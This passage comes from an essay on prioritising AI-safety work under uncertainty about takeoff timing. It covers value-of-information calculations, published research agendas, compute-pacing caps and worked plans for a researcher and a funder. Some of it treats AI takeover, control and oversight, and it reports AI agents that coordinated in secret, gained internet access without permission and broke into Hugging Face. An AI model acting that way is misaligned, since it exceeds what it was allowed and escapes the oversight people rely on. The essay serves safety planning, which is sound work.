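This funder should plan mainly for 2035, even though 2027 is more likely. A researcher who could remove 1.5 points in the 2027 world would get a product of 0.16 there and should plan for 2027. The funder and the researcher can agree completely about the future and still be right to plan for different scenarios.

The answer changes again for work that improves the future without reducing the risk of AI takeover, such as preventing coups. That work is useful only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI comes later, so it tentatively suggests planning for AI to arrive around 2045. This is its least certain recommendation, because people working on safety currently have close ties to the leading companies and may have lost that influence by then.

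Uncertainty about when AI will transform the world reduces the value of slow projects less than people often think. Ord gives a one in five chance that it will happen within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. METR published its evidence of acceleration seven months after Ord's essay. For someone who now puts the chance at 60%, the book keeps only 40% of its expected value, and it is worth writing only if, given time to have an effect, it would do at least 2.5 times as much good as the best quick alternative.

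Another mistake is to choose the plan you would regret least if it proved wrong. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, lists minimizing regret among the common errors in planning for AI. In the example of A and B, wrongly choosing B removes 0.7 points less than choosing A would, and wrongly choosing A removes 0.6 points less than choosing B would. Someone limiting their worst regret would therefore choose A whatever the odds. But if the chance that fast takeoff dominates were only 10%, A would remove 0.28 points on average and B would remove 0.75.

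### Guesses, linked questions and delay

A fair criticism is that people invent most of these probabilities. Forethought calls some of its own numbers "illegible guesses" and says it could have ranked the 2027 world first if it had made them on another day. A researcher who wants funding can also pick a probability that makes the answer look valuable, and a precise-looking result can hide that choice.

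The best way to test a ranking is to change the guesses and see whether the order changes. If the chance that fast takeoff dominates is anywhere between 40% and 80%, perfect knowledge in the example is worth between 0.12 and 0.32 points. That always ranks above an answer worth 0.01, so the group doesn't need to argue about whether 60% is right. Cotton-Barratt's comparison fails this test, because taking everyone's lowest estimates makes work on early AI about an eighth as valuable as work on later AI, while taking the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. When a ranking is that sensitive, the group may do better to improve the estimates first, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, since few people had tried to make them.

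A deeper problem is that the method assumes a complete list of options and outcomes. In the forum discussion *Value of Information*, a graduate student in operations research objects that choosing a career is more like a search, because finding the options is harder than picking one. People also can't predict what they are likely to find on a new subject before doing any research. Both points apply strongly to AI strategy, where the most useful result might be a plan nobody has proposed. A group could reserve a fixed share of its research time, perhaps a fifth, for open-ended work that it doesn't rank.

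The value of answering one question can also depend on answering another. For example, a treaty might remove 1.5 points of risk, but only if rivals would accept inspectors and the inspectors could find hidden data centres. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and the alternative plan removes 0.9 points for certain. Learning that rivals would accept inspectors raises the treaty's expected result only to 0.75 points, so the group would still choose the alternative. The same is true of the other question, so a list that scored each separately would put both at the bottom. Yet answering both is worth 0.15 points, because there is a 25% chance that the treaty turns out to be 0.6 points better than the alternative.

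Overlap causes the opposite error. Two teams that each settled whether fast takeoff dominates would produce 0.24 points of value in total, not 0.48. Jackson and colleagues handle linked quantities by valuing them as a group. For example, their pollution model uses four numbers to describe how exposure leads to strokes, which they treat as one item because any new data would probably inform all four. Strategic questions can be grouped too, and research on a group can start with the question that takes the least work to answer. If it shows that rivals would refuse all inspectors, for instance, nobody needs to study how well inspectors could search.

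The formula also assumes that only one group makes decisions. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model of how fast to spend money on research and influence, assumes that a single funder controls the whole budget. But if one funder moves ten million dollars into preparing for 2027, others may move the same amount out. Answers can also do harm when rivals learn them. For example, a convincing study of which country was ahead could remove the leader's reason to share the gains from AI. Before funding work on a question, a group should therefore consider who else will see the answer.

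Finally, research can become an excuse for delay. Ord warns that people can't wait for the uncertainty about AI to clear, because it probably won't until the events have begun and only crude responses are left. But studying a question seldom requires everyone to stop. Suppose the group choosing between A and B has a year, and its study takes three months. If the whole group waits for the result, it loses a quarter of the year, worth 0.17 points. If most of the group starts on A and can switch later, the study still provides three quarters of its value, or 0.018 points, and takes up the time of only the few people who carry it out.

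Waiting makes more sense before an irreversible act. Suppose a project could disable a rival's computers tomorrow. It estimates a 70% chance that this would remove 3 points of risk, and a 30% chance that the rival would retaliate, adding 5. Attacking now has an expected gain of 0.6 points. But knowing how the rival would respond would raise the expected gain by 1.5 points, so a three-month study with a 25% chance of finding out is worth about 0.38. If three months' delay would add 0.2 points of risk, the project should wait for the study.

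## How would the answers change which work is worth doing?

The answers to the open questions about AI-empowered projects would move people and money between different kinds of work on reducing existential risk from AI. These include doing alignment research, measuring what is happening inside AI laboratories, developing verification tools and treaties, protecting models from theft, building safeguards against seizures of power, making society more resilient, and improving the values and institutions that will shape the future.

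The table gives two plausible answers to each question. Work that "loses" deserves less effort than it otherwise would, but seldom none.

| Question | One answer | What gains and loses | Another answer | What gains and loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely and how fast is takeoff? | Likely within two years, and over in months | Gains: measurement, security. Loses: values and institutions | Gradual, over decades | Gains: resilience, values and institutions. Loses: emergency security |
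| How much existential risk comes from fast takeoff? | Most of it | Gains: alignment, verification. Loses: resilience | A minority | Gains: resilience, safeguards against seizures of power. Loses: alignment |
| How long would safety last after the risk period? | Indefinitely | Gains: alignment, verification. Loses: resilience | A few centuries | Gains: resilience, values and institutions. Loses: verification for a one-time ban |
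| Which aim is best? | End the risk period quickly | Gains: alignment, security. Loses: values and institutions | Slow down and keep options open | Gains: verification, measurement, safeguards. Loses: security that only protects one project's lead |
| Could a single project succeed under proper control? | Yes | Gains: security, safeguards. Loses: treaties | No | Gains: treaties, resilience. Loses: security against states |
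| Can people rely on AI workers? | Yes, for most safety research | Gains: measurement, treaties. Loses: alignment research by humans | No | Gains: alignment research by humans, treaties for a long pause. Loses: alignment research by AI |

### The answers that move the most effort

The speed of takeoff determines which work can finish in time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, discusses Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, an institution built this way could have only its interim agreements in place by then. People who expect a fast takeoff should therefore write agreements that are useful from the first month, while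 those who expect to have decades have time to negotiate better ones.

Extra security may help or do harm, depending on whether a single project could succeed. A project that has to keep its lead should make theft as hard as it can. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, also consider the kind of sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. There, security has to keep models away from terrorists but still let rival states see what a project is doing and interfere. An engineer who made a data centre impossible to spy on could make war more likely. Designing security that admits inspectors but keeps out thieves is a safer choice for someone who doesn't know which world to expect.

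The reliability of AI workers determines how much a delay can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the control problem takes 10,000 researcher-years and that 500 people are working on it. Without AI they need 20 years. If a pause gives them AI labour equivalent to 20,000 researchers, and all of it is reliable, they need about six months. If they can trust only 5% of it, they need almost seven years. The calculation ignores work that has to happen in sequence, so all three times are probably too short. Still, someone who trusts AI workers can reasonably ask governments for a one-year slowdown, while someone who doesn't should treat that year as time to arrange a much longer slowdown.

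Answers to the other three questions would redirect less effort, at least for now. How long safety would last has an enormous effect on the value of ending the risk period, but few people could use knowledge of the risk in the year 3000 to change their plans for next year. The share of risk from fast takeoff matters most to large funders, who can move money between AI and other dangers. The choice of aim becomes important when a project is about to do something irreversible. Until then, the work worth doing is mostly similar under each aim.

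### Work that stays useful

Measurement inside laboratories is useful under almost every answer, because it provides warning if a fast takeoff is coming and can stop governments from adopting expensive emergency rules if one isn't. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI workers, because nobody can estimate the returns to research effort well without those figures. They also want companies to report how they decide to use new systems internally, which would help outsiders judge how far a company trusts its AI workers.

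The details in public reports that help outside experts also help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish more about the science and general capabilities of AI, and points out that this was once normal. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how performance grows with computing power. To keep sensitive figures from competitors, companies could give them to auditors and publish only the totals, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

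Verification tools are nearly as robust. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's review from 1 December, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let governments switch the data centres back on for permitted work, so a pause would cost less and governments would be more likely to agree to it. These tools would still be useful if governments waited twenty years to sign a treaty.

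Safeguards against seizures of power also belong on this list, since a small group could abuse powerful AI after either a fast or a slow takeoff. The value of human alignment research depends more on the answers. This research could be essential if AI workers are unreliable and there is time for humans to do it, but much of it could be redundant if AI soon does the same work well.

### What the published agendas assume

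Four research agendas recommend different work largely because they start from different answers.

| Agenda | Takeoff | AI workers | Who should be in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superhuman AI in the 2020s or 2030s | Too dangerous to rely on | An international body that can halt development |
| Chan and colleagues | An intelligence explosion is possible and may be near | Supervision is an unsolved problem | Companies and governments that can check one another |
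| AI Futures Project | Very fast unless governments intervene | Useful after a slowdown, under guard | The United States and China, by agreement |
| MacAskill | Fast enough to need preparation now | People may rely on their advice too little | Several countries, or one with power widely spread |

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions under four possible trajectories. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them until researchers know how to proceed safely, which could take decades. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies make most of the decisions. In "Threat of Sabotage", fear of attack holds every country back. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of each trajectory as follows.

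| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The preference for a halt follows from these ratings, which depend heavily on the belief that people will lose control of superintelligence by default. MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, argues that even a country that won the race would not keep its advantage, because its AI systems would end up with the power. Someone who thinks the control problem is fairly easy would rate the national project's risk of losing control much lower, although the dangers of war and lock-in would remain.

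A halt's low risk ratings also have to be weighed against the difficulty of getting one. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe to 10%, but an attempt to arrange one has only a 20% chance of success, and failure would leave the risk at 60%. The attempt carries a 50% risk overall, so a national project with a 45% risk would be slightly safer. MIRI's best reply is that the off switch is worth building even for people who doubt a halt will be needed, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats. MIRI also expects a halt to carry a greater risk of authoritarian lock-in if it comes after one country has gained a decisive advantage.

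Light-Touch no longer describes American policy very well, given the Commerce Department's intervention against Anthropic's models in June. Barnett and Scher expected governments to become more involved as AI became more important, and events have supported that expectation.

Chan and colleagues prioritize visibility into automated research, ways to steer or constrain it, and preparation for its effects. Governments wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether an explosion will happen, because they would prepare now and act as evidence arrived. To steer or constrain research, they could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, arrange to pause particular research workloads, and require isolated computers for risky tests. Isolation is needed because in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained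 internet access without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. To prepare for the effects, governments would write emergency plans, rehearse them in war games and adopt AI in their own work, with legal limits on its use.

This approach is sensible when nobody knows which answer is right, but it relies on governments recognizing the evidence and acting on it quickly. It also gives them powers they could misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except its favourite.

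Many of the topics in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* matter only if governments have already greatly slowed the intelligence explosion. Examples include how to limit the growth of robot production when robots, unlike chips, have no natural measure of performance, and how to spend an imagined $100 trillion defence budget in the mid-2030s. Someone who expects no deal to slow AI has little reason to work on them.

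Other topics on the list are useful in any case, such as how to detect covert projects, how often comparable agreements have decayed, and how much software progress depends on large experiments. The AI Futures Project also wants people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, including an indefinite halt, limits on the number of chips, and an international project modelled on CERN. This is a good check on its own position, because a plan that nobody has worked through in detail can look better than it is.

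MacAskill assumes that survival is only part of the problem, so his agenda covers the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, better ways to make collective decisions, and AI that helps people reason. He thinks applied research on these subjects is currently more valuable than theoretical research. He also puts more weight than many safety researchers do on giving AI good values, as well as making it obey. Such an AI could advise people to be more considerate if they stay in control, and might at least treat them well if they don't. But companies want predictable products, and an AI with strong values of its own may be harder to correct.

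Plans for a single project look worse on this view because they concentrate power, but MacAskill offers an argument in their favour. Suppose the value of the future is the product of how well humanity handles five challenges, each scored at random between 0 and 1. If different people handle each challenge, the scores are independent and the average product is 1/32, or about 3%. If one decision-maker gets the same score on all five, the average product is 1/6, or about 17%, even though the average score on each challenge is unchanged. The product is higher because one thoughtful ruler could get everything right, while separate groups will probably fail at something. MacAskill thinks the terrible record of centralized power calls for great caution about this argument. The argument also assumes that one failure spoils everything, and a world with several centres of power may be better at correcting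 its failures.

### Where the agendas agree

MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Chan and colleagues, and MacAskill all want governments to be able to slow AI development, and they all expect to need some way of tracking computing power. They disagree about how to use the ability to slow development. MIRI would use it for a long halt and the AI Futures Project for a managed slowdown, while Chan and colleagues would keep it ready in case the evidence gets worse. MacAskill mainly wants to give people more time before they make permanent decisions. Technicians can build the monitoring equipment without settling this disagreement first.

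The idea also has support inside the companies. IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This agreement is encouraging, but the four or five findings aren't independent, because the groups read and cite one another and a Forethought researcher is one of Chan's co-authors.

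The most concrete version of the shared idea is a system of verified compute disclosures, which the AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026. A company would log every job on its chips and classify each one by whether it helps make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any slowdown that leaves the chips on needs something like this, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on computers that nobody was monitoring.

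Lifland also explains why delaying training runs isn't enough. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, so capabilities could jump once regulators approved the next run. Rivals might also steal the methods before they were used. A limit on research compute slows the discovery of new methods.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, and the rest for customers and safety. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their example starts at 66%, so its capability research would lose more than three quarters of its compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut makes an explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. By that estimate, the cap would lengthen a six-month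 explosion to about 19 months, a delay of about 13 months, which is close to Larsen and Dean's figure.

Cheating would reduce the benefit. In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined attempts to evade it, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, and the delay would shrink from thirteen months to about nine. They say even the full year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange a lasting agreement.

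American officials may fear that such a cap would let China take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. If American companies cut capability research from 66% of their compute to 15% while Chinese companies stayed at 66%, the United States would still have about twice as much compute for this research. But if the American compute were split equally among five companies and China pooled all of its own, China's project would have more than twice as much as any one of them. Parrack acknowledges this problem and the risk that export controls on chips will fail. A cap is therefore much safer for a country that can combine its companies' research in an emergency, though doing so would also concentrate power.

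The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments start with a simpler measure, a temporary pause on improving the best models, enforced for example by making companies use all their compute to run existing ones. Regulators could add more precise rules as they learned how to check compliance.

### A researcher who expects takeoff in 2027

A machine-learning researcher might think there is a 60% chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and start a fast takeoff. The researcher could begin a three-year project in alignment theory or help build the auditing system for compute disclosures. The benefits in the next table are invented and in arbitrary units.

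| | Fast takeoff in 2027 | Later or slower takeoff | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Auditing | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

The researcher should work on auditing, even though alignment theory has the largest potential benefit. The two options are equally good when the chance of a fast takeoff in 2027 is 50%, so the choice is not very secure. The researcher should decide now what evidence would reverse it.

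One useful sign would be whether AI progress accelerates again by mid-2027. Suppose the researcher sees a 30% chance of no further acceleration if a fast takeoff is coming that year, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Seeing no further acceleration would lower the probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to 36%, and the researcher should then switch to alignment theory. A second acceleration would raise the probability to 84%.

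The researcher should also watch what AI can do outside AI research. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. An AI could be superhuman at that work and still need years of slow data collection to match experts in other fields. If so, there could still be time for other work after a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, and projects lasting two or three years would become more attractive.

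Politics could change the choice sooner. If no company had agreed to audits by the spring and no government was about to require them, the auditing system might be worth 1 unit in a fast takeoff instead of 4. Its expected benefit would fall to 1.4, below that of alignment theory. But alignment theory would still contribute nothing in the scenario the researcher thinks most likely. A better choice might be a three-month project that tests whether AI workers sabotage safety research, or one that improves a laboratory's defences against theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if a company trained one soon.

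Mowshowitz reports that Christiano's timeline is even shorter, and that he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Anyone who agrees should choose work that produces something usable by early 2027, and should probably join an existing team, since a new organization could spend those months hiring.

### A funder who expects a gradual transition

A hypothetical foundation will give away $50 million a year for thirty years. Its director has read *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, and expects AI to transform society over several decades, but still sees a 20% chance of a fast takeoff within three years.

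The foundation has thirty years to pay for slow work, such as resilience, better institutions and the training of new researchers, but only three in which to prepare for an early takeoff. Suppose each doubling of spending on either scenario does the same amount of good if that scenario happens. The best division of the whole $1.5 billion then matches the probabilities of the two scenarios, so 20%, or $300 million, should go to preparing for a fast takeoff. That is more than the $150 million the foundation will have to give in the first three years, so all of that money should go to urgent work. Even if a doubling did only a third as much good in the fast scenario, urgent work should still get about $115 million of the $150 million.

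So a funder who expects a gradual transition may still have good reason to fund urgent work first, in case the transition is fast. But the calculation overstates the case for doing so. It assumes that slow work can wait until 2030 without any loss, although some of it needs an early start, and that good urgent projects could absorb $50 million a year. A reasonable compromise would be to spend about half of the early budget on urgent work, favoring verification tools and safeguards that would also be useful in a slow transition.

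The other half could go to work that takes a long time to mature. This could include work on disasters that humanity would survive, since MacAskill argues that they could destroy democracies and leave people less trusting and cooperative. The foundation could also pay for research on the rights of digital minds, and for lawyers to draft expiry clauses for major laws. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years.

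The director should also prepare for emergency spending. MacAskill suggests that donors could pay for AI to do large amounts of strategy research once it is good enough at it, perhaps just before a takeoff. The foundation could agree in advance on who may approve such spending within a day, how much they may spend, and which questions the AI should study first.

The director should move more money to urgent work if several companies start improving their software faster and faster without a matching increase in experimental compute. This would be the strongest reason to do so, especially if AI also began to make rapid progress in fields where feedback is slow. Evidence of a large covert project would be another reason. A forecaster's new date should have little effect on this decision if it rests on the same METR assessment the director has already considered.

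Other news should lead the director to move money towards slow work. If large donors put a billion dollars into verification, the foundation's $25 million a year would add much less there. If AI took over most AI research and progress then levelled off for two years, the director could stop treating an early takeoff as a serious possibility and spend almost the whole budget on the decades ahead.
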